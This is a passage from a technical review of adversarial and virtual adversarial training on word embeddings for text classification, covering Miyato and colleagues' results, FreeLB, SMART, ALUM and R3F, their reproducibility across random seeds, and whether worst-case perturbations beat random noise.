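One step is usually enough. In the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the error rate was 14.18% with one step, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the next one, and warn that this may not hold for every model and dataset.

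One step should suffice for a simpler reason when a sentiment classifier has only two labels. Its prediction is a single probability, and to this approximation only one direction in the input changes it. Multiplying almost any random vector by $H$ once gives that direction. The sign is random, so the perturbation is as likely to make the model more confident as less confident, whereas ordinary adversarial training always pushes the prediction away from the correct label.

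The full training loss adds the average divergence to the ordinary loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{labelled}}L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{N'}\sum_{\text{all texts}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid X+r)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of labelled texts, $N'$ is the total number of labelled and unlabelled texts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The hat on $\hat\theta$ means the prediction on the clean text stays fixed during the update, and only the prediction on the perturbed text moves towards it. In the 2015 experiments, fixing the clean prediction further improved results on new data.

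### What unlabelled text contributes

It may seem odd that a text without a label can help a model learn labels. The simplest classifier, logistic regression, shows how. It multiplies the input by a weight vector $w$ and turns the result into a probability $p$ for one of two labels. For this model, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues derive the approximate size of the virtual adversarial penalty:

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2\,\|w\|^2$$

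The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 when $p=0.99$, so a text at $p=0.5$ contributes about 25 times as much to the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the decision boundary, where $p=0.5$, to a region with few texts. That helps if texts with the same label tend to form clusters, because a boundary in the gap between clusters doesn't split them.

The 2017 paper demonstrates this on 1,008 artificial points in a plane, only eight of which were labelled. Early in training, the boundary ran through the unlabelled points, and the model gave different labels to points in the same cluster. As training went on, the boundary moved away from the points, and the labels spread from the eight labelled points to the rest of their clusters.

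According to the formula, shrinking $w$ also reduces the penalty. A model with $w=0$ gives every text the same probability, whatever the perturbation, so its virtual adversarial loss is as low as possible, but it is useless as a classifier. Only the ordinary loss on the labelled texts prevents this outcome.

### Results on five datasets

Miyato and colleagues tested both methods on three sentiment datasets and two topic datasets. The baseline had the same architecture and pretraining, and it already used dropout on the embeddings, a common form of regularisation that sets random parts of the input to zero during training. The figures are error rates on the test set.

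| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec (reviews of electronics) | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |

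On IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, the baseline made 1,848 errors. Adversarial training made about 295 fewer, and virtual adversarial training about 370 fewer. That gave virtual adversarial training an error rate of about 5.91%, narrowly better than the previous best of 5.94%, which came from a more complicated model. Virtual adversarial training also used IMDB's 50,000 unlabelled reviews, but the baseline had seen them during pretraining, so access to more text can't explain the whole difference. Adding random noise to the same reviews only lowered the error rate to 6.78%.

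All of these figures are clean accuracy. The study did not attack the models or test them on challenge sets.

Rotten Tomatoes is the exception in the table, because virtual adversarial training alone raised the error rate there from 17.9% to 19.1%. The training data contained fewer than 10,000 labelled sentences and 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that, because the labelled sentences were few and short, the virtual adversarial loss on the unlabelled examples outweighed the ordinary loss, so training favoured predictions that were stable under perturbation over correct ones. This would be a mild form of the collapse that logistic regression shows at $w=0$. Adding the adversarial loss, which uses labels, lowered the error rate to 16.6%.

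The explanation is plausible, but Miyato and colleagues did not test it, which they could have done by giving the virtual loss a smaller weight. The failure did not recur when Sato and colleagues ran the method on the same dataset with their own code. Virtual adversarial training lowered their error rate from 17.36% to 14.26%, a larger gain than on any other dataset in their study. The test set has only 1,066 sentences, so the original 1.2-point rise in error amounts to about 13 more misclassified sentences. The failure probably reflects the settings of one experiment more than a general problem with short texts.

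### How well the gains hold up

Sato and colleagues reproduced the IMDB result in their paper. Sato's public code for reproducing Miyato and colleagues' work comes with different figures, with a much stronger baseline.

| IMDB error rate | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% |
| Sato and colleagues | 7.05% | 6.12% | 5.69% |
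| Sato's public code | 6.62% | 6.35% | 5.82% |

The error rates after adversarial training agree closely, but the baselines differ by up to 0.77 points, so the gain from adversarial training ranges from 0.27 to 1.18 points. With 25,000 test reviews, each error rate has a standard error of about 0.16 points from the choice of reviews alone, which makes a gain of 0.27 points hard to distinguish from chance. The gain from virtual adversarial training is between 0.80 and 1.48 points and is less likely to be due to chance. However, the page for Sato's code lists an error rate of 6.40% for virtual adversarial training with the TensorFlow code, well above the published 5.91%.

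Results on the topic datasets were less consistent. On DBpedia, Sato and colleagues found almost no effect, with error rates of 0.94% for the baseline, 0.92% with adversarial training and 0.91% with virtual adversarial training. On RCV1, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 12.01% to 10.93%, but virtual adversarial training lowered it only to 11.80%. Sato and colleagues lacked the resources to pretrain large language models, so their baselines on these two datasets were weaker than the original ones.

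The method also worked on a task that labels every word instead of the whole text. Sato and colleagues trained a model to find grammatical errors in essays by learners of English. Adversarial training raised its score from 39.21 to 42.28 on $F_{0.5}$, a measure out of 100 that penalises false alarms more than missed errors. Virtual adversarial training had no large body of unlabelled text to learn from in this case, and it scored 41.81, slightly lower than the version that uses labels.

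### "Good" and "bad" move apart

Language-model pretraining gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. Opposites like "good" and "bad" fit into most of the same sentences, so their embeddings are often close together, even though a sentiment classifier needs to tell them apart.

Miyato and colleagues looked at the nearest neighbours of "good" and "bad" after training on IMDB, using cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", at a distance of 0.361. It was 19th after adversarial training, at 0.463, and 21st after virtual adversarial training, at 0.464. "Good" fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Words of similar sentiment, such as "decent", "great" and "nice", became the nearest neighbours of "good".

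The 15 nearest neighbours of "great" were closer to it after both kinds of adversarial training (0.159 to 0.331 away) than in the baseline or with random noise (0.244 to 0.399), so the training did not simply push all words apart. But "good", a much weaker form of praise, dropped from third to 15th among those neighbours after virtual adversarial training.

Miyato and colleagues explain that adversarial training prevents a small change from inverting the meaning of a sentence. If "good" and "bad" have nearly the same vector, a small shift can turn praise into criticism, and the model can lower its adversarial loss by moving the two vectors apart. The change in distance is modest, equivalent to an angle of about 57 degrees instead of 50, and the drop in rank looks large mainly because many words lie at similar distances. The evidence also covers only a few words that the researchers picked.

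The mechanism works the same way for meaningful and spurious words. If a director's name happened to predict positive reviews in the training data, the model could lower its adversarial loss by moving that name away from other names, just as it separates "good" from "bad".

Sato and colleagues compared the direction of each word's perturbation with the directions from that word to all the others in the vocabulary, and found that it barely matched any of them. In one essay, the closest match for the perturbation of "practise" was the misspelt "UNFORTUNETELY".

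They then built a version in which the perturbation must be a weighted combination of the directions to a word's ten nearest neighbours. The gradient determines the weights, and the largest weight shows which replacement the perturbation most resembles. On IMDB, the restriction barely changed the error rate, which fell from 6.12% to 6.08% with labels and from 5.69% to 5.66% in the virtual version.

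Some of the replacements preserved the review's meaning. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" in a scathing review changed the trained model's prediction from negative to positive. But in a positive review, the perturbation of "better" pointed towards "worse", a replacement that could make the original label wrong.

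## What did it gain on pretrained transformers?

Transformers soon replaced the LSTMs that Miyato and colleagues had used. A transformer, such as BERT or RoBERTa, processes all the tokens of a text together instead of one after another. These models are much more accurate even before adversarial training, which leaves less room for improvement. In 2019 and 2020, three teams that included Microsoft researchers published FreeLB, SMART and ALUM, adversarial training methods that still raised accuracy.

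Most of their results are scores on GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that includes MNLI, QQP, SST-2 and RTE. The others include CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing), STS-B (how similar two sentences are) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). Researchers choose their settings using development sets, whose labels are public, so development scores tend to be slightly too high. A server scores the final answers on test sets, whose labels are hidden.

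### FreeLB: keeping every gradient

The one-step method treats the loss as linear within the radius. Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies less on this approximation, because it takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta_t=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_{t-1})}{\|g(\delta_{t-1})\|}\right)$$

Here $g(\delta_{t-1})$ is the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ shrinks any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ back to length $\varepsilon$.

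Standard PGD training updates the weights using only the final perturbation. But every backward pass on the way there can also give the gradient for the weights, at almost no extra cost. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", uses all of these gradients. For each batch of texts, the method of Zhu and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$.
2. Run the model forward and backward on the perturbed embeddings, which gives one gradient for the weights and one for the embeddings.
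3. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation one PGD step along the embedding gradient.
5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the weights once, using the total.

This approximately minimises

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal{I}_t}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{I}_t$ contains the perturbations that $t$ steps can reach from $\delta_0$ without leaving the radius.

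Suppose the gradients for one weight at three successive perturbations are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. PGD training would use only the last, 0.7, while FreeLB uses the average, 0.4. An earlier method, FreeAT, updates the weights after every step. Each perturbation is therefore slightly out of date, because its gradient was computed before the latest update.

The averaging has the same effect as a larger batch. With 32 texts and $K=3$, each update averages the gradients of 96 perturbed texts, but these are three versions of each text with the same label, so they contain less information than 96 different texts would. Zhu and colleagues still expect better results on new data than from PGD. They cite a theorem that a learning method invariant to $T$ transformations can have a generalisation error up to $\sqrt T$ times smaller.

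The first of the $K$ perturbations is random noise, because the search has not yet begun. Zhu and colleagues used $K=2$ for MNLI and $K=3$ for RTE, so half of the weight gradient on MNLI and a third on RTE come from random perturbations.

The $K$ passes for each update are why training with FreeLB took 1.8 times as long as usual in Ivgi and Berant's tests.

Dropout complicates the search. RoBERTa's fine-tuning switches off a random part of the network on every forward pass, so each step would compute its perturbation for a slightly different network. FreeLB therefore keeps the same parts switched off (the same "dropout mask") for all $K$ steps. On RTE, RoBERTa-large had a median accuracy of 85.6% with plain fine-tuning, 87.1% with FreeLB and a new mask at each step, and 88.1% with one mask throughout. On CoLA, the corresponding scores were 67.6, 69.3 and 71.1. (CoLA scores are Matthews correlations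 multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 0.)

### What FreeLB gained

FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score on the GLUE test sets from 78.3 to 79.4. Its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE but fell from 84.8% to 83.5% on MRPC. For RoBERTa-large, the overall score rose from 88.5 to 88.8. Both RoBERTa scores come from ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, and FreeLB's ensemble used seven models per task. Both scores are also above GLUE's human baseline of 87.1, so by September 2019 the benchmark had little room left to separate the best systems.

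Single models give a clearer comparison. The table shows development-set medians for RoBERTa-large over five runs that differed only in random seed, with the standard deviation after each median.

| Task | Training examples | Plain fine-tuning | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 85.6 ± 1.7 | 88.1 ± 1.2 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.7 ± 0.5 | 91.4 ± 0.7 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.2 ± 0.2 | 92.7 ± 0.1 |
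| CoLA | 8,500 | 67.6 ± 1.3 | 71.1 ± 0.9 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.6 ± 0.3 | 96.8 ± 0.2 |

FreeLB's large gains are on RTE and CoLA, small datasets whose scores vary widely. On the three largest datasets (MNLI, QNLI and QQP), it scored 0.3 to 0.4 points above RoBERTa's published results.

Zhu and colleagues also tested FreeLB on question answering. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that simple retrieval can't answer, it raised RoBERTa's test accuracy from 64.44% to 65.36%. The higher figure in their abstract, 67.75%, comes from a model that had also trained on other question sets. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, development accuracy rose from 77.56% to 78.81%. However, the published RoBERTa had already reached 78.43%, and FreeLB beat it by only 0.1 points on the test set (72.2% against 72.1%).

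### SMART: two penalties

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds two penalties to the ordinary loss to reduce overfitting. A model with hundreds of millions of weights can fit a few thousand labelled examples too closely and lose some of what it learned in pretraining.

One is a form of virtual adversarial training:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_s\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),f_\theta(x_i)\big),\qquad \ell_s(P,Q)=\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$$

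Here $x_i$ holds the embeddings of text $i$, and $\tilde x_i$ is their perturbed version. The penalty $\ell_s$ adds the divergences in both directions. If a perturbation moves two probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.42 and 0.58, $\ell_s$ is about 0.026, twice the divergence in one direction. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ limits the change in each number in the embeddings separately, rather than the overall length of the change.

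The other penalty, the Bregman proximal term, discourages large changes from one update to the next:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\theta)+\mu\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_s\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_{\tilde\theta_t}(x_i)\big)$$

$L(\theta)$ is now the average loss on the clean texts, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the penalties. $\tilde\theta_t$ is a running average of the model's earlier weights. The last term compares the predictions of the new and averaged weights on the same clean text, without any perturbation, so the weights can change freely as long as the predictions change slowly.

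In practice, a training step goes as follows:

1. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to each number in the embeddings.
2. Take one gradient step that increases the divergence from the clean prediction.
3. Clip every number to within 0.00001 of its original value.
4. Make one weight update that reduces the ordinary loss and both penalties.
5. Update the running average, which keeps 99% of its old value for the first tenth of training and 99.9% after that.

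Each step needs several extra passes through the network, including one with the averaged weights, which must be kept in memory as a second copy of the model.

SMART's perturbations are much smaller than FreeLB's. RoBERTa-large has 1,024 numbers per embedding, so for a text of 100 tokens the longest perturbation SMART allows has a Euclidean length of 0.0032. FreeLB's radii for the tasks in the table above were 0.15 to 0.6, roughly 50 to 190 times as large.

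### What SMART gained

On the GLUE development sets, SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, and its CoLA score from 54.7 to 59.1. BERT-base gained only 0.1 points on SST-2. SMART also raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 90.2% to 91.1% on MNLI and from 86.6% to 92.0% on RTE.

Jiang and colleagues report that SMART beat FreeLB on six of eight tasks, but the MRPC comparison appears to be a mistake. They compare SMART's F1 score of 92.1 with FreeLB's 91.4, which Zhu and colleagues had reported as accuracy. SMART's accuracy was 89.2%, lower than FreeLB's.

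On the GLUE test sets, a single RoBERTa-large model with SMART scored 88.4. A version that combined SMART with multi-task learning (training one model on several tasks together), data augmentation and some ensembles scored 89.9, slightly above the 89.7 scored by T5, which has 11 billion weights compared with RoBERTa's 356 million. The large gain on RTE is less clear in the test results, where the single SMART model scored 87.9% and the plain RoBERTa ensemble scored 88.2%, though an ensemble has an advantage over a single model.

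Jiang and colleagues also removed each penalty in turn from BERT-base:

| Training | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 | MRPC (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 89.0 |
| Proximal term only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Adversarial penalty only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Both (SMART) | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 91.3 |

The adversarial penalty accounts for most of the improvement on MNLI, but on RTE the proximal term alone gives 7.3 of the 7.7 points gained, without any adversarial perturbation. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, so almost any restraint on fine-tuning may help. The RTE baseline of 63.5% also looks weak, since BERT-base had scored 66.4% on the test set.

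Multi-task learning helped BERT-base more on RTE than SMART did. It brought accuracy to 79.1%, and adding SMART raised that to 81.2%. When Jiang and colleagues adapted the multi-task model to SNLI with 549 training examples, SMART improved its accuracy from 82.1% to 82.7%. With the full 549,367 examples, the gain was 0.1 points.

### ALUM: adversarial pretraining

FreeLB and SMART perturb embeddings only during fine-tuning. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied the idea to pretraining as well. Their method, ALUM, has the objective

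$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\delta}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),f_\theta(X)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is again virtual adversarial training, but $\alpha$ is now its weight instead of a step size. In BERT's pretraining, the model fills in missing words, and the "label" $y$ is the original word. Other words often fit equally well, such as "coffee" for the last word of "She drank a cup of tea". Liu and colleagues therefore argue that, under perturbation, it is better to keep the model's own prediction stable than to push it towards the original word. They found that pretraining benefits from a large $\alpha$, and set it to 10 for pretraining and 1 for fine-tuning.

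ALUM uses one gradient step ($K=1$) and the same limit of 0.00001 per number as SMART. It has no proximal term, because Liu and colleagues found that the term required a lot of computation and was largely unnecessary if the model first trains normally. They pretrained BERT-base on Wikipedia for 500,000 ordinary steps, then for 500,000 steps with the adversarial penalty.

Liu and colleagues report that an adversarial step takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one. To make the comparison fair, they trained a control model, BERT+, for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which they say took about as long as ALUM's million steps. If the 1.5 figure is right, ALUM's million steps, half of them adversarial, took only as long as 1.25 million ordinary steps, so BERT+ had more computing time than a fair comparison required.

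All three models then went through the same ordinary fine-tuning. In SQuAD, a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, and version 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer.

| Pretraining | SQuAD v1.1 (F1) | SQuAD v2.0 (F1) | MNLI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (1 million steps) | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5% |
| BERT+ (1.6 million steps) | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0% |
| ALUM (1 million steps) | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8% |

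ALUM scored 2.3 points higher than BERT on SQuAD v1.1, but longer training alone accounted for 1.1 of those points, which leaves 1.2 for the adversarial penalty. The same comparison leaves 2.4 points on SQuAD v2.0 and 0.8 on MNLI. Few studies in this field control for longer training. Each ALUM pretraining run took ten days on 16 graphics processors, and the table gives only one score per model, so the variation between runs is unknown.

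Liu and colleagues also continued the pretraining of RoBERTa-large for another 100,000 steps. Ordinary training raised its MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while ALUM raised it to 90.9%. ALUM made no difference on QQP, and the STS-B score fell from 92.4 to 92.1. The researchers also report gains on ANLI and Adversarial SQuAD, two test sets designed to make models fail.

### Why image classifiers lose accuracy instead

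In image recognition, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues cite drops of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *RanAT4BIE* (Chen, Lv and Su, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which PGD training lowered accuracy by 7.76% on CIFAR-10 and 18.97% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories.

Liu and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why text is different, and leave both to future work. One is that adversarial pretraining resolves the conflict. Most studies that found a conflict used only labelled data, and some that reduced it also used unlabelled data. Adversarial pretraining can't be the full explanation, because FreeLB and SMART improved accuracy without it.

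The other hypothesis is that perturbing embeddings tends to produce points that resemble real data ("on-manifold" perturbations), and that learning to handle these points helps the model with new examples. But Sato and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations barely matched the direction from one word's embedding to any other's, which makes the hypothesis less plausible, at least for single words.

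Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, from earlier work on representation collapse. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage the general-purpose representations learned in pretraining, and adversarial training may limit the damage. This would fit the ablation of SMART, where a term that only slowed changes in the model's predictions did almost as well on RTE as the adversarial penalty.

The radius may also matter. A defence for images has to use a radius as large as the attacks it should resist, even if that lowers clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues were not defending against an attack, so they could choose the radius that worked best for each task. Small perturbations can help image classifiers too, and virtual adversarial training began as a way to improve their performance on new images. So part of the contrast probably comes from researchers' different goals.

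### How much could be luck?

Fine-tuning results depend on the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. To measure the effect, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the seeds. Their best run on RTE reached 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported 70.0% and 70.4% for the same model. This improvement of about 7 points is almost as large as SMART's gain on RTE, though it took 625 runs to find. RTE's development set has only 277 sentence pairs, so FreeLB's median gain of 2.5 points there amounts to seven more correct answers.

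Results vary less across random seeds on larger datasets. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the standard deviation over five seeds was about 4.3 points on RTE and 0.3 on the larger QQP (variances of 18.22 and 0.07).

The best check on FreeLB and SMART is *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022), which compares them with plain fine-tuning over 25 seeds. The table shows means and standard deviations on the development sets.

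| Model and task | Plain fine-tuning | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, RTE | 70.1 ± 1.8 | 71.9 ± 1.9 | 72.2 ± 2.4 |
| BERT-large, MRPC (accuracy) | 87.6 ± 0.9 | 87.9 ± 0.8 | 87.9 ± 0.6 |
| BERT-large, CoLA | 60.5 ± 1.5 | 63.4 ± 1.4 | 63.2 ± 1.2 |
| BERT-large, STS-B | 89.4 ± 0.5 | 90.3 ± 0.3 | 90.1 ± 0.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, RTE | 81.0 ± 3.0 | 82.9 ± 2.4 | 82.4 ± 1.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, MRPC (accuracy) | 88.5 ± 0.9 | 89.7 ± 0.6 | 88.6 ± 1.0 |
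| RoBERTa-large, CoLA | 65.3 ± 2.0 | 64.9 ± 1.2 | 65.8 ± 1.2 |

For BERT-large, both methods improved RTE, CoLA and STS-B by more than three standard errors, so different seeds are unlikely to explain those gains. The improvement on MRPC is small enough to be chance. The results for RoBERTa-large are weaker. FreeLB lost 0.4 points on CoLA, where the original paper reported a gain of 3.5. SMART's lead over FreeLB on RTE, almost four points in the SMART paper, also disappeared. (The table leaves out STS-B for RoBERTa-large because the 2022 paper gives two baselines, 91.29 and 91.99, and the gain disappears with the higher one.) The 2022 paper proposes a rival method, so its authors may have tuned FreeLB and SMART less carefully than their inventors did.

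A real gain of this size is easy to miss in a single run. If the scores follow a bell curve and each method gets one run, plain fine-tuning of BERT-large would beat FreeLB on RTE about one time in four.

SMART made almost no difference on SQuAD. Over five seeds, the mean F1 score rose from 92.95 to 92.99 for BERT-large and from 94.26 to 94.38 for RoBERTa-large. The effect was somewhat larger when the same SQuAD-trained RoBERTa models answered questions from six other datasets. SMART raised the mean score by 0.1 to 2.1 points on five of them and lowered it by 0.3 points on the sixth, a set of biomedical questions.

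Better settings for ordinary fine-tuning can also raise scores on the small datasets. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) describes a simple strategy without adversarial perturbations that raised mean scores on RTE, MRPC and CoLA over 25 seeds and made the results much less variable. Some of FreeLB's and SMART's gains on these tasks may therefore come from correcting unstable fine-tuning.

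### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these methods, mainly with models of about BERT's size. Chen and colleagues used PGD, FreeLB, SMART and the one-step method when training PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, to find biomedical terms and the relations between them. They report that adversarial training improved the results but took much more computing time. Their own method saves time by perturbing only a random selection of batches.

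FreeLB is also a standard baseline in papers about defending models against attack. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), it had the highest clean accuracy of all the methods compared on SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs, with 88.79% compared with 86.93% for plain fine-tuning. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses the radii from the original FreeLB paper, with $K=3$. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) applies adversarial training to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small number of weights.

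Adversarial training's extra compute remains a reason to choose another method. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, tried FreeLB on the smaller of its two models. FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as a configuration with a KL-divergence penalty, which takes less compute. For the larger model, the entry dropped FreeLB and kept the penalty.

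## Does the gain come from the worst-case direction or from any noise?

Adversarial training uses its extra compute to find the perturbation that increases the model's loss the most. If random noise on the embeddings helped just as much, that search would be unnecessary, and the worst-case direction couldn't explain the gain. Researchers have reported conflicting results on whether random noise helps as much.

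### How much can random noise change the loss?

Miyato and colleagues call it a "common misconception" that adversarial training is equivalent to training on noisy examples. They argue that in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a step along it barely changes the loss. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle $\phi$ between them. For a random direction in $n$ dimensions, its average size is

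$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos\phi|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

By their count, the average IMDB review has 239 words, and each word's embedding has 256 numbers, so $n=61{,}184$ and the average overlap is 0.0032. If the loss is close to linear, random noise changes it by about 0.3% as much as a worst-case perturbation of the same length, and is equally likely to raise or lower it.

Noise also has an effect through the curvature of the loss. The virtual adversarial penalty is approximately $\tfrac12 r^{\top}Hr$, so the worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ gives $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2h_1$, where $h_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$. A random one gives, on average,

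$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12 r^{\top}Hr\big]=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n}\,(h_1+h_2+\dots+h_n)$$

With two labels, only $h_1$ is above zero, so noise penalises the same thing as virtual adversarial training, but 61,184 times more weakly. To match virtual adversarial training at a radius of 5, which worked well on IMDB, the noise would have to be about 247 times as long, or about 1,240. The normalised embeddings of an average review have a total length of only about 247, so the noise would be about five times as long as the embeddings and would obscure the text.

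A larger weight on the penalty could compensate instead, but the penalty would then vary widely from one random draw to the next. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues give this variance as one reason noise did worse in their image experiments. The other reason is that noise smooths the model in every direction, while virtual adversarial training concentrates on the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive.

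### Replacing the perturbation with noise

To test the argument, Miyato and colleagues replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise.

| Training on IMDB | Random noise | Worst-case direction |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled reviews only | 7.20% | 6.21% |
| KL penalty, with unlabelled reviews | 6.78% | 5.91% |

The baseline error rate was 7.39%, so noise gave 16% as much improvement as adversarial training and 41% as much as virtual adversarial training. Both versions in the second row use the same penalty and unlabelled text, so the remaining 0.87 points come from the direction. But noise with the penalty helped far more than the calculation above predicts, so the calculation must be incomplete.

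Noise also did little to separate "good" from "bad". "Bad" was still the sixth-nearest neighbour of "good", only 0.016 further away than in the baseline.

The DBpedia results don't show whether the worst-case direction matters. The error rate was 0.85% with noise and 0.79% with adversarial training, a difference of about 42 errors on 70,000 test pages, which could be due to chance.

The IMDB comparison may be unfair to noise, because the paper mentions tuning the radius only for the two adversarial methods. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by choosing the best settings for each method separately. The error rate was 1.11% for the baseline, 0.84% with noise and the KL penalty, and 0.64% with virtual adversarial training. The worst-case direction reduced error more than noise did there too, though noise gave more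 than half of the improvement.

### R3F: the penalty without the search

The main evidence on the other side comes from a team at Facebook. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, propose a method called R3F, which minimises

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X),\,f_\theta(X+z)\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)\ \text{ or }\ z\sim\mathcal{U}(-\sigma,\sigma)$$

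Here $z$ is random noise with $\sigma=0.00001$, drawn from a normal or uniform distribution, and $\ell_s$ is the two-way KL divergence that SMART uses. R3F is therefore close to SMART without the proximal term or the gradient step used to find the worst perturbation.

The paper counts an ordinary training step as equivalent to 3 forward passes of computation, an R3F step as 4, and a FreeLB or SMART step as at least 6. The R3F figure is probably too low, because the penalty's gradients flow back through both the noisy and clean passes.

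The table shows scores for RoBERTa-large on the GLUE development sets. "Improved fine-tuning" means longer training and a corrected version of the optimiser, with no perturbation.

| Training | QQP | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.2 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| Improved fine-tuning | 92.2 | 69.4 | 96.9 |
| SMART | 92.4 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| R3F | 92.4 | 71.2 | 97.0 |

R3F's scores are each the best of ten runs. On CoLA, Aghajanyan and colleagues compare its 71.2 with FreeLB's 71.1, which Zhu and colleagues had reported as the median of five runs, so the comparison favors R3F.

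The medians over ten runs are a better guide. On MNLI, they were 90.2% for plain fine-tuning, 90.8% for improved fine-tuning, 90.85% for SMART and 91.1% for R3F. On SST-2, they were 96.6% for SMART and 96.2% for R3F. R3F and SMART are about equal on these figures, and most of SMART's advantage over plain fine-tuning on MNLI disappears once the baseline has better settings.

Because R3F needs less computation, the team could also try it on summarisation. On Reddit TIFU, a set of forum posts, it raised the ROUGE-1 score of BART, a pretrained model that generates text, from 24.19 to 30.31. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the score rose only from 44.16 to 44.38. The paper doesn't compare R3F with an adversarial method on these tasks.

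Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute the gains to less representational collapse, and Chen and colleagues favour the same explanation for adversarial training. Aghajanyan's group fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a new output layer for each of six other tasks. On every task, R3F or a variant of it did better than both SMART and plain fine-tuning.

Later researchers stated the claim more strongly than the scores support. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) states that R3F outperforms FreeLB and SMART, and therefore omits both from its comparisons.

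R3F removes the search for the worst-case direction but keeps the consistency penalty, so its results don't show that noise alone is enough to produce the gain. They may not even show that the noise matters, because it should hardly change the prediction. The noise is no larger than the tiny perturbations that SMART allows, and for a text of 100 tokens its average overlap with the gradient is only 0.0025.

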